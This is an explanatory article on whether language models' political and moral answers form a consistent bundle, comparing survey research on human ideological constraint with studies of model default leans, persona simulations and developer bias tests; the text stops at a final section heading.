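# Do language models' political and moral views come as a bundle?

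## What it would mean for a model's politics and morals to form a bundle

Political scientists use *constraint* to mean how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. A public has high constraint if people who want higher taxes on the rich also tend to want looser immigration rules and stricter gun laws, while their opponents tend to reject all three. Moral psychologists describe a related pattern in which liberals and conservatives give different weight to concerns such as care, loyalty and purity when they judge right and wrong. Where both patterns are strong, politics and morals form something like a bundle, and someone who knows one part can guess at the rest.

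Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer political and moral questions, and many researchers have measured which way those answers lean. Whether the answers form a bundle is a separate question. Evidence about people is a natural place to start, partly because most people's views are less consistent than political commentators tend to assume.

### Constraint in human opinion

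The idea goes back to *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964), which defined it in two ways. Static constraint is how well an observer could predict a person's other attitudes from one known attitude. Dynamic constraint is the probability that, if one attitude changed, the person would see a need to change another to compensate. A single survey can measure static constraint, but measuring dynamic constraint requires observing a change in one attitude and then checking whether the others change.

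Converse compared 1958 candidates for the US Congress with a cross-section of that year's electorate. Both groups answered questions on domestic policy (jobs, aid to education, housing, fair employment for Black Americans) and foreign policy (economic aid, military commitments, isolationism). He computed a coefficient for every pair of questions, ranging from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation, and then averaged the absolute values.

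| Average association | Candidates for Congress | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Between domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Between foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | .25 | .11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | .39 | .11 |

A candidate's view on housing predicted the same candidate's view on foreign aid slightly better (.25) than an ordinary voter's view on housing predicted that voter's view on schools (.23). Converse also sorted interview respondents by how they talked about parties and candidates. Only 2.5 percent fully used an abstract yardstick such as liberalism and conservatism, and another 9 percent came near it. The largest share, 42 percent, talked about which groups in society would gain or lose. In a later interview, 37 percent could attach no meaning to the distinction between liberal and conservative. Converse concluded that wide-ranging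 constraint is found mostly in a small, politically engaged minority.

The one exception was a pair of questions about the treatment of Black Americans, one on schools and one on jobs and housing. Answers to the two correlated at .57 among the public and only .31 among the candidates. Ordinary voters did connect issues when both plainly concerned the same visible group.

Even if beliefs are only weakly correlated across people, each person's beliefs could be tightly connected in their own way, with the individual patterns canceling out in the aggregate. To address this, Converse compared the same people's answers over time. On a typical policy question, only about 65% took the same side two years later, when 50% would have done so by chance. He took this to mean that many respondents had no opinion and answered more or less at random, while a hard core held a fixed view.

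Achen (1975) attributed the same instability to vague survey questions, which yield noisy answers even from people whose opinions are steady. Random noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so vague questions could partly explain the weak constraint. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, averaged many questions on the same broad subject so that the errors would cancel, and found stable opinions throughout the public. The size of the correction depends on how much of the instability is error, which is what Converse and his critics disagree about. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions*, a more recent study, puts random error at 23 percent of the variation in answers to issue questions. Error of that size would shrink a correlation by roughly a quarter, too little to explain the difference between Converse's public and his candidates. If all of the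 switching that Converse recorded was error, the correction would be far larger.

Even so, the critics have not shown that most of the public is ideological. Coppock and Green (2020), in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?*, review the later literature and report an estimate that only about 20 to 40 percent of Americans hold opinions with static constraint. They also note that correcting for measurement error raises the correlations between opinions, but that these remain higher for issues in the same domain than for issues in different domains.

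Party loyalty complicates matters further, because American voters have become more partisan without becoming much more consistent. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, used national election surveys from 1972 to 2004 to follow two correlations over time. The correlation between people's issue positions and their party rose substantially. The correlation between one issue position and another barely moved. Their explanation is that the parties drew apart, which made it easier for voters to pick the one that suited them, while the voters' own mix of opinions stayed as it was. (Wealthier and politically sophisticated voters were an exception and did grow more coherent.)

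If party is the only thing that links two issues, the correlation between them is the product of each issue's correlation with party. Two issues that each correlate with party at .4 would correlate with each other at only .16. People who answer every question by following the party line will therefore show much stronger correlations between issues than real partisans do. This is an obvious risk with a language model prompted with the words "strong Republican".

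Low correlations between domains are also why researchers often score economic views (taxes, welfare, regulation) separately from social ones (abortion, sexuality, the place of religion). A voter who wants a bigger welfare state and a ban on abortion is left-wing on one scale and right-wing on the other. A single average would put that voter in the centre, next to people with mild views on everything. Which views go together also changes over time. Converse pointed out that the American temperance movement, which by his day seemed a natural ally of the small-town Republican right, had important allies on the urban left some eighty years earlier. Whether one dimension is enough therefore depends on the population and the time, and there is no reason to assume the answer in advance for a model.

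### Moral foundations and political identity

Researchers usually use moral foundations theory to study the moral half of the bundle. Jonathan Haidt and his collaborators proposed that moral judgement starts from quick, emotional intuitions, which fall into five groups: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity (also called sanctity). Oliver, Crawley and colleagues explain in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines* that the theory's proponents sort these five foundations into two sets. Care and fairness are the *individualizing* foundations, which protect individuals' rights and welfare. Loyalty, authority and purity are the *binding* foundations, which hold groups together.

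The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or MFQ, a 30-item survey in two parts. In one part, respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the other, they rate their agreement with moral statements. One loyalty statement, from the items Graham, Haidt and Nosek used in 2009, is "Loyalty to one's group is more important than individual concerns." A fairness statement from the same set is about the discomfort of letting a friend cut into a long line. Each respondent gets five scores.

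The claim that liberals and conservatives have different moral profiles comes from a study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek. Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models*, describe one of its samples, which had 2,212 volunteers with a median age of 32, of whom 1,174 called themselves liberal and 500 conservative. Liberals gave care and fairness clearly more weight than the other three foundations, known as the binding foundations. Conservatives spread their weight more evenly over all five, so the two groups differed most on the binding foundations. Because the participants were volunteers and liberals outnumbered conservatives by more than two to one, the sample is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size in the general population.

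Part of the link between the MFQ and politics comes from the wording of the items. One fairness item is about rich children inheriting money while poor children inherit nothing, and one authority item is about men and women having separate roles. A respondent's views on inheritance tax would largely determine their answer to the first, and their views on feminism their answer to the second. A correlation between MFQ scores and ideology therefore partly reflects a real psychological association and partly reflects overlap in content, and this will also be true for language models.

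Researchers differ on whether people's moral intuitions shape their politics or the other way round. Haidt's account puts intuition first and treats political attitudes as growing out of it. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2017), in *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, reasoned that if so, a person's moral foundations should be stable, partly heritable, and able to predict later changes in political attitudes. They found that people's scores changed a good deal over time, with little sign of heritability and little evidence that changes in the scores accounted for changes in political views. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, compared the two directions using two panel studies and one nationally representative study, and found consistent evidence that ideology predicts moral intuitions.

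These results are evidence against a simple intuition-first account, but they are not conclusive. A panel study can show which change came first, but it can't rule out a third cause, such as a religious conversion, that changes both politics and morals. Achen's point also applies here, because answers to a noisy questionnaire will look unstable and predict poorly whatever the underlying psychology. Oliver and colleagues also cite some experimental evidence in favor of the account, from studies in which conservatives were more likely to support climate policy when researchers rewrote the arguments for it in terms of purity or loyalty. These experiments suggest that moral language can influence political views, although they do not show that anyone became a conservative because of a concern with purity.

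Researchers also dispute the five scores themselves. Comparing two groups on a questionnaire requires its items to relate to one another in the same way in both, so that a given purity score means the same thing in each. Oliver and colleagues cite evidence that the theory holds across cultures, but also cite Iurino and Saucier (2020), who tested the MFQ in 27 countries and questioned whether its structure holds up. The number of foundations also varies, since the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a related set of short moral scenarios, add liberty as a sixth. The grouping into individualizing and binding concerns is a useful summary of many human samples, but a researcher who wants to use it for a language model has to check that it fits.

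### How a language model comes to give political answers

A developer first trains a model to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, in a vast amount of human writing. This step, called pretraining, exposes the model to political argument from every side. The developer then trains the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its output, which makes it helpful and polite and also shapes how it handles contested subjects. Oliver and colleagues expect this later training to reflect some of its designers' values. The prompt also affects the model's answers. In *persona prompting*, a researcher tells the model who it is before asking it questions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives an example that begins "You are a 45-year-old White man" and later calls him a strong Republican. A model's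 "views" are the pattern in the answers that this training and prompting produce, whether or not the model believes anything.

The way models are trained gives a reason to expect such patterns to be tidy. Converse thought that constraint owes less to logic than to social transmission. A few people work out which positions belong together, and everyone else receives the result as a package. He distinguished knowing *what goes with what* from knowing why, and he attributed the public's weak constraint to much of this information never reaching most people. Pretraining gives a model plenty of text about what goes with what, including party platforms, opinion columns and online arguments, and politically engaged people probably write a disproportionate share of it. A model may well learn the packages better than the average voter has, but it could learn which opinions people combine without combining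 them in its own answers.

### Three tests that can disagree

Converse's coefficients describe correlations across thousands of people who gave different answers. A researcher can't compute such a correlation from a single respondent, however dogmatic, or from a model that answers each question once with no persona. "Bundle" can therefore mean at least three things for a model, and a researcher would check each one differently.

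Researchers can test for three kinds of bundle. To test for a *uniform lean*, they ask the model about many issues without assigning it an identity and check whether its default answers fall on the same side. To test for *covariation across personas*, the counterpart of static constraint, they have the model answer as many different people and check whether the personas that are left-wing on one issue are also left-wing on others. To test for *cross-issue transfer*, the counterpart of dynamic constraint, they change the model's position on one issue, usually by further training, and then ask about issues the training didn't cover.

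Each has a moral version. A model's default MFQ answers may resemble those of liberals, its scores on the binding foundations may rise when it answers as a conservative, and training it on political material may shift its moral answers, or training it on moral material may shift its political ones. Such training is also the closest researchers can come to testing the causal order disputed in humans, whether moral views shape political ones or the reverse, because they can't retrain a person on tax policy alone and then give them the MFQ.

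An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. Suppose three models answer questions on taxes and immigration, and each answer gets a lean score from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). With no persona, all three models score −1 on both issues, so they show the same mild left lean on the test for a uniform lean. A researcher then asks each model to answer as four different people.

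| Persona | Model A: taxes | Model A: immigration | Model B: taxes | Model B: immigration | Model C: taxes | Model C: immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolteacher | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Union electrician | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shop owner | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| Banker | +2 | +1 | +2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The ordinary (Pearson) correlation takes each score's distance from the average for its issue, multiplies the two distances for each persona, adds up the products, and divides by a term for how spread out the scores are:

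r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

In models A and B, every average is 0 and every sum of squares is 10. For model A the products are 2, 2, 2 and 2, so r = 8/10 = .8, and each persona leans the same way, left or right, on both issues. For model B the products are 2, −2, 2 and −2, so r = 0, and a persona's view on one issue doesn't help predict its view on the other. Model B's electrician is left-wing on taxes and right-wing on immigration, and its banker is the opposite.

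Model C ignores the personas and gives the same mildly left answer eight times. All its distances from the average are 0, so the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. The correlation is undefined rather than zero, because without any variation in the answers we can't compute whether they move together.

A model that is only close to this state causes more trouble, because the formula then returns a number. Suppose that model C's answers for the schoolteacher change to −2 on both issues while all its other answers stay at −1. The correlation is then 1. If instead the schoolteacher's answer changes only on taxes and the electrician's only on immigration, the correlation is −.33. Two changed answers can produce either result, so a correlation from a model that barely responds to its personas means little unless the researcher also reports how much the answers varied.

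The transfer test can disagree with these other measures. Suppose the researcher trains each model on right-leaning answers about taxes until its default score on taxes goes from −1 to +1. Model A, whose personas' opinions line up neatly, might still have a default of −1 on immigration, because it had learned how different sorts of people combine their opinions and the training changed only what it says about taxes. Model C, which showed no measurable correlation, might go to +1 on immigration too, because the training made right-wing answers more likely on every topic.

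People show at least half of this pattern. Coppock and Green tested for dynamic constraint by randomly assigning participants to read one of four published opinion pieces or none. The pieces argued for libertarian positions on transport funding, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. All four criticized government waste or interference, so readers could easily have applied the same reasoning to the other subjects. The participants came from two online samples of the general public and a sample of 2,181 members of a political and professional elite, including congressional staff and journalists. The elite had much higher static constraint. Its answers correlated at .22 across domains, compared with .06 and .00 in the public samples.

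The opinion pieces moved opinions on the issues they addressed by .42 and .25 standard deviations in the public samples and by .22 in the elite sample. Opinions on the other issues moved by an average of .02 standard deviations or less in every sample. Pooled across the three samples, the spillover was 1.4 percent of the direct effect, with a confidence interval from −8 to 6 percent. So even people whose opinions correlate did not adjust one when another changed. Coppock and Green suggest that elites may hold matching opinions because others chide them for being inconsistent, which would be a social pressure rather than a mental link.

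The issues may have been too far apart. In a second experiment, the researchers stayed within one subject. They asked whether employers should have the right to refuse to hire gay men and lesbians, and for half of the respondents they specified employers with deeply held religious convictions. This wording raised agreement by about .44 points on a seven-point scale. Answers to the follow-up questions, on officials who object to same-sex marriage and on prayer in schools, hardly changed, and in a larger replication the only statistically significant shift was in the opposite direction from the one expected. Coppock and Green mention one exception in the literature, Broockman and Kalla (2016), who found that doorstep conversations about transgender rights also changed opinions on gay rights.

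None of this predicts what a model will do. Reading one article is a mild intervention, while further training alters the weights that produce all of a model's answers, so there is more reason to expect spillover in a model than in a newspaper reader. Coppock and Green's reasoning about causes still applies, though. If an intervention changes only the target issue, the change cannot have come through a shared belief system. If it changes other issues too, a shared system is one explanation, and another is that the intervention acted on those issues directly. For example, training examples about taxes might also contain insults aimed at environmentalists, which could directly affect the model's views on the environment. A researcher who wants to attribute cross-issue transfer to a bundle has to keep the training material to one issue, in both topic and tone.

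## Checking whether a model's own answers lean the same way on every issue

Most studies of political bias report a model's average lean, which doesn't show whether the model leans the same way on every issue. On a scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), an average of −1 could come from a model that scores −1 on every issue, or from one that scores −2 on three quarters of the issues and +2 on the rest. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a score for each issue domain and an estimate of how much those scores would differ by chance.

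### How to run the test

The researcher collects questions from several domains and words them so that agreeing is the left-wing answer to half and the right-wing answer to the other half. Otherwise a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads will appear to have political views. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) gave six models writing tasks on 107 propositions from Swedish politics. When the tasks were worded neutrally, no model's texts mostly opposed any proposition. Grok's texts mostly supported 50 of the propositions and DeepSeek's mostly supported 38, while GPT's were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77. The paper warns that the choice and wording of the propositions may explain part of this, and that support shouldn't be read as a left or right lean because the propositions point in different political directions.

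The order of the answer options matters too. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found an extreme case in the base version of Mistral Nemo, which has only been pretrained. On every question, it chose whichever of "Support" or "Oppose" came first. Researchers should therefore ask each question several times, in several wordings and with the options in both orders. They can average those answers to score the question, then average the question scores to score the domain. They should also count refusals separately in each domain, because a score for abortion means little if the model declined most of the abortion questions.

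The last step compares the spread between domains with the spread inside them. If every domain has the same number of questions, the variance of the question scores splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the domain averages + average variance within domains

Suppose two models each answer 25 questions, five in each of five domains, with left-wing answers scored −1 and right-wing answers +1. Model D gives one right-wing answer in every domain. Model E gives five right-wing answers on policing and none anywhere else. Both models have an average of −0.6 and a total variance of 0.64, but only model E leans differently on different issues. It averages +1 on policing and −1 on the other four domains, so its variance lies entirely between domains. Model D averages −0.6 in every domain, so all of its variance is within domains.

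Real results fall in between, and they are hard to interpret when a domain has few questions. If a model had the same 20 percent chance of a right-wing answer on every question, its average over five questions would still have a standard deviation of 0.8/√5, or about 0.36. With 20 questions per domain, the standard deviation would be about 0.18.

### Forced choices, open answers and voting records

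Most researchers force the model to choose between fixed options. This is easy to repeat and score, and the answers can be compared directly with those of people who took the same survey. But it can produce an opinion where the model would normally have summarized both sides. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) compared multiple-choice and open-ended prompts on two models of the time, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. According to *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley et al., 2025), the multiple-choice format often led to neutral answers or refusals, while the open answers were more ideological and leaned more towards the libertarian right. So the format can change which way a model appears to lean, as well as how strongly.

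Open answers are closer to what users see, but they have to be scored, usually by a second language model called an LLM judge, which may make mistakes or have a lean of its own. Asking the model to describe its own politics is no substitute for scoring its answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models placed themselves near the centre, but their answers to individual propositions were on the libertarian left.

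A third source of questions is the record of votes in a legislature or court. Researchers know how real politicians voted on each bill, so they don't have to decide which answer is the conservative one. But it is often hard to tell from a short description of a bill which party backed it, and many bills pass with support from both. A model may also repeat the ruling in a famous court case because the case was in its training data.

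### Placing models on the same scale as people

Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models, including some from 2026, with American voters, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices. The voter data came from 60,000 respondents to the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a national survey, and covered 46 policy questions in eight issue areas. The other data were 1,221 floor votes by members of Congress since 2007 and 1,749 Supreme Court cases from 2006 to 2026. Each model answered as a voter, a member of the House of Representatives or a justice. The survey prompt, for example, began "Pretend you are a U.S. voter being surveyed about your political preferences." This gives the model a minimal persona with no political identity.

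The researchers analyzed the survey with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 46 answers that varies most across respondents. This sum is a respondent's position, and a model's position is calculated from its answers with the same formula. The sum accounts for 32 percent of the variation in respondents' answers, leaving more than two thirds unexplained, as one would expect from Converse's work.

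For the justices, they used an item response model, which estimates the positions of the voters and the character of the cases together. In its standard form, the probability that justice *i* takes a given side in case *j* is

P = Φ(β_j θ_i − α_j)

Here θ is the justice's position, β is how sharply the case divides left from right, α is how hard it is for that side to win votes, and Φ converts the result into a probability. They used a related two-dimensional method for Congress.

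The three comparisons gave different pictures:

- As legislators, the models fell mostly between the two parties on the main dimension, and on the liberal side of a second dimension concerned with civil rights.
- As justices, all the models shown were to the left of John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, the court's moderate conservatives.
- As voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal ones were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

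The order of the models also changed. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models as a legislator and among the most liberal as a voter, while Phi 3.5 MoE was the reverse. Aldahoul and colleagues therefore describe their estimates as positions a model expresses in a particular role, not commitments it holds in every context.

They also tested whether the wording of the survey prompt affected the answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers match and 0 when they match no more often than chance. Among the 33 models that kept answering, kappa averaged .77 when they reworded the voter instruction, .72 when they dropped the pretence that the model was a voter, and .62 when they asked the model to answer as a language model. They conclude that the positions hardly depend on the wording. That seems fair for a model's overall position but less so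 for single issues. For a model that supports and opposes proposals about equally often, a kappa of .7 means that roughly 15 percent of its answers changed, and most of the eight issue areas have only four to eight questions.

### Can a moderate average hide strong opposed positions?

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that the models appear politically moderate because their strongly partisan positions offset one another. Readers can check this against the paper's issue scores, which put the average strong Democrat at 0 and the average strong Republican at 1. The last column gives the simple mean of the eight scores.

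| | Health | Guns | Immigration | Abortion | Climate | Police | Spending | Executive orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median voter | .39 | .33 | .44 | .26 | .14 | .43 | .25 | .17 | .30 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | −.21 | 1.05 | .50 | .70 | .37 | .44 | −.24 | .11 | .34 |
| GPT-4o | −.21 | −.02 | .00 | −.34 | −.26 | −.52 | −.24 | −.15 | −.22 |

A model can have a moderate average score while leaning left on some issues and right on others. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's average is almost the same as the median voter's, but it scores to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare and spending, and slightly to the right of strong Republicans on guns. The standard deviation of its eight scores is .41. GPT-4o's scores vary less, with a standard deviation of .16, and none of them is above 0.

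Some of Claude's spread may be noise, however. Its answers were less stable than GPT-4o's when the researchers removed the instruction to pretend (a kappa of .64 against .88). The immigration score is based on four questions, and most models score .00, .50 or .94 on it. This suggests that one changed answer can move a model about halfway from strong Democrat to strong Republican. The researchers repeated the exercise with the 2024 survey, whose questions and domains differ somewhat. Claude scored .99 on guns and policing, so its conservative result on guns looks fairly reliable, but its abortion score fell from .70 to −.21.

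Claude is also not typical. Across all models and issues, about half of the scores are to the left of the average strong Democrat and only about 3 percent are to the right of the average strong Republican, so there is little on the right to offset the scores on the left. The most common pattern is a left lean that is strong on healthcare, spending, climate and welfare and weaker on guns, immigration and taxes.

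A model can also score to the left of the average strong Democrat without holding extreme views. On healthcare, 32 of the 39 models with scores have exactly −.21, presumably because they gave the liberal answer to every question. Some strong Democrats disagree with their party on at least one question, so anyone who always gives the liberal answer will score to the left of their average.

The study's main measure of inconsistency doesn't settle whether a model leans the same way on every issue. It codes each of the 46 answers as +1 (conservative) or −1 (liberal) and takes the variance. The models average .60, about the same as strong partisans (.61) and below the median voter (.79), and the researchers conclude that models are about as consistent as the most partisan voters. But when every answer is +1 or −1, the variance is always 1 minus the square of the mean, so a variance of .60 means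 only that about 82 percent of the answers went one way. The measure just restates the size of the average lean, and it would give models D and E the same score. The table of issue scores is much better evidence about consistency.

A similar calculation on votes in Congress and the Supreme Court gave the models variances of .66 and .99, where 1 would mean siding with each party equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute this scatter to the texts, which rarely make clear which side is conservative. If they are right, a model's survey answers look orderly partly because survey questions have an easily recognised political direction.

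### Other languages and earlier consistency studies

Gurgurov and colleagues tested how much the default lean changes with wording and language. They gave seven open models the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements, in 14 languages and with 11 versions of the prompt. The test produces two scores, one from economic left to right and one from libertarian to authoritarian. In all three model families, the larger models were further towards the libertarian left. Aya-Expanse-8B's results were scattered around the centre, while the 32B version's results clustered tightly in the libertarian-left quadrant for nearly all languages.

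A model's lean sometimes varied with the language of the test. In Turkish, Aya-Expanse-8B scored on the authoritarian right. Although Aya-Expanse-32B's scores clustered together, they differed significantly in 53 of the 91 possible language pairs on the social score and 44 on the economic one. English was usually among the languages in which models scored furthest left, so an English-only test will tend to overstate how far left a model leans in other languages.

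The 11 versions changed only the instruction around each statement (for example, "What is your view on the following proposition"). The results therefore show that changing the instruction has little effect in some models, but they don't show the effect of rewording the statement itself. Two scores are also too few to check consistency across issues. The social score combines 45 questions on subjects as different as religion, sex and punishment, so opposite leans on them could cancel out.

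Ceron and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, separated the policy domains. They used questions from voting-advice websites in seven European countries and varied both the questions and the prompts. Gurgurov and colleagues report that the models with more than 20 billion parameters leaned further left overall but were inconsistent across domains, for instance left-wing on climate and right-wing on law and order. Some of the American scores are similarly inconsistent, such as Mistral Large's .84 on policing and −.46 on immigration.

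In this literature, "consistency" can also mean giving similar answers to paraphrases, translations and related questions on one topic. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models for this in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?* and found that they are mostly consistent, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. A model could be consistent in this sense on every topic and still be left-wing on one and right-wing on another.

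### Open answers and developers' own tests

Forced-choice questions may elicit positions that users rarely see. Aldahoul and colleagues took 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and sent the users' questions to five newer models. Three LLM judges then labelled each answer liberal, conservative or neutral. They labelled 64 to 80 percent of each model's answers neutral, and the rest were more often liberal than conservative for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took strong positions in the survey, but 80 percent of its answers to these questions were neutral.

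Grok 4.1 Fast was the clearest case of opposed positions. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and economic systems. Overall, 20 percent of its answers were liberal and 13 percent were conservative. These figures are rough, because the judges agreed only modestly (an average kappa of .38) and each graded some answers from its own developer's models. Still, *PoliticsBench* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It scored eight models in 20 role-play scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven models scored between 19 and 39, while Grok averaged −7.8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Grok's standard deviation was 30.8, compared with 13.0 for Claude.

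Developers mostly test whether a model treats the two sides alike. Anthropic has reported such assessments for each of its models since February 2025, using pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, a model gets one request to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and another to argue that it weakens it. *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* gives Anthropic's scores for 2025 models: 95 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 94 for Claude Opus 4.1, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

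The choice of judge affected at least one of these scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check that used GPT-5 as the judge on 250 prompts. The two judges differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers even-handed when one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test built from realistic, open-ended conversations. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 showed less bias than the company's earlier models, and quotes Anthropic's admission that there is no agreed definition of political bias.

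Paired prompts count bias toward either side, so a left-wing bias on healthcare can't cancel a right-wing bias on guns, as it could in an average lean. But the total doesn't show which side the model favors. A model that always favors the left could score 66 percent, and so could one that favors the left on some issues and the right on others.

### One dimension or many separate pressures

If a model leaned left by the same amount on every issue, two explanations would fit its default scores equally well. A single left–right dimension inside the model could influence all of its political answers, or training could have pushed each issue to the left separately. For example, people who rate a model's answers might prefer those that favor wider access to healthcare and those that take climate change seriously. Training on these ratings could move the model's answers to the left on both issues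 without linking them inside the model.

Evidence about when the lean appears doesn't show whether it is one general tendency or dozens of particular answers. Aldahoul and colleagues compared base and finished versions of three models on the survey questions. Most of the base versions were near the political centre. The finished versions had shifted left by 1.0 to 3.4 points, which put them close to strong Democrats on a scale where strong Democrats and strong Republicans are about 7 points apart. The later training evidently matters a great deal, but it could have produced the lean in either way. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the training text also contributes, since much of it leans liberal or reflects expert consensus.

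If a single left-right score determined all of a model's answers, the model furthest to the right on abortion should also be furthest to the right on policing and climate. Among the eight models that Aldahoul and colleagues compare in detail, Claude is the most conservative on abortion, Calme on policing and Gemini on climate. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) found that prompting could shift some positions but not others, and that in disputes between countries with different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used. Both results suggest that a model's politics are at least partly specific to the issue, though a shared dimension could still explain some of the lean.

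A model's default answers can't show how large the shared part is, because they give only one score per issue. Comparing many models adds some variation, but models from the same company share much of their training, and models from different companies may learn from similar text. A stronger test has to vary a single model's answers, as the persona and transfer tests do.

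## Comparing simulated respondents with real ones

Researchers can compare a model's constraint with that of real people by giving the model a short description of each respondent in an existing survey and having it fill in the questionnaire as that person. The simulated public has the same make-up as the real one, so researchers can compare the correlations between issues in the two.

Social scientists first used this method hoping to replace some expensive surveys. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to build "silicon samples" from the backgrounds of real American respondents. Li, Li and Qiu (2025) point out in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* that Argyle and colleagues mainly checked the results for broad groups, such as how each party's supporters voted. They also report that Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated opinions resembled real ones on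 average but varied too little. The relationship between respondents' characteristics and their opinions also often differed from the real one, and was sometimes reversed. So simulated respondents can match the real averages and still hold the wrong combinations of opinions.

### How closely simulated opinions go together

Bang and colleagues compared simulated respondents with real ones using three American surveys. The first was an online panel of 622 people, who answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Most of them answered the same questions again ten days later. The second was a sample of 856 people from the 2024 General Social Survey, with 12 questions on redistribution, crime and guns, abortion and sexual morality, civil liberties, and confidence in institutions. In the third, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

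Each simulated respondent had the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of a real one. The researchers ran two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, on all three surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on the first. They measured constraint much as Converse did, by averaging the absolute values of the correlations between questions from different issue domains. The table shows this and three other measures divided by their values among real respondents, so a value of 1 matches the real respondents.

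| | Correlation between domains | Gap between the parties | Spread within a party | Variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, online panel | 1.73 | 1.84 | .91 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, General Social Survey | 2.36 | 1.39 | .83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 1.58 | 1.55 | .87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, online panel | 2.80 | 1.76 | .56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 3.23 | 1.56 | .63 | 3.21 |
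| Gemma, spending survey | 2.04 | 1.76 | .62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, online panel | 4.65 | 2.23 | .41 | 7.56 |

The models simulated people who were, in Converse's terms, ideologues. Their opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Sampling error can't account for this, because the same ratios between two separate groups of real respondents were .98 to 1.08 for the correlations and 1.01 to 1.20 for party. Within domains, where real people's opinions already go together, the simulated correlations were closer to the real ones, at 1.2 to 2.4 times as high.

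GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four measures, so a more capable model did not simulate a more realistic public. But its interface did not provide answer probabilities, so the researchers had it answer all 14 questions in one reply, while they read the two open models' probabilities for each question. Answering in one reply allows a model's later answers to be conditioned on its earlier ones, which can make them more consistent, so some of the difference between GPT-6.1-Sol and the open models may come from the format.

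### Majority answers and over-constraint

Li and colleagues offer an explanation for the lack of variety. Suppose that a share *p* of some group holds a view, and that a model speaking for a member of the group gives this view with probability *q*. The chance that it matches a randomly chosen member is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

A model trained only to be right as often as possible should always give a group's majority view. If 60 percent of a group supports a proposal, always answering "support" is right 60 percent of the time, while answering "support" at random 60 percent of the time is right only 52 percent of the time. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 and three Llama 3.1 models about abortion and unauthorized immigration, using questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies. They report severe homogenization, meaning that the models gave minority opinions within each group too rarely.

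The same logic would also produce strong correlations between issues, even where real opinions are only weakly correlated. For example, two proposals might each have the support of 60 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans, with the parties equal in size. If opinions on the two proposals are independent within each party, they correlate at only .04 in the whole population. If every simulated Democrat gives the Democratic majority's answer and every simulated Republican gives the Republican majority's, the correlation is 1.

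It is less clear whether models are trained this way. Pretraining penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next word. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true proportions, so the best prediction for a group split 60 to 40 is 60 to 40. The argument fits later training better, where raters or automatic graders reward one good answer. Li and colleagues present the argument as a hypothesis, and Bang and colleagues' results are consistent with it but do not test it.

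### Why adding noise makes the correlations look right

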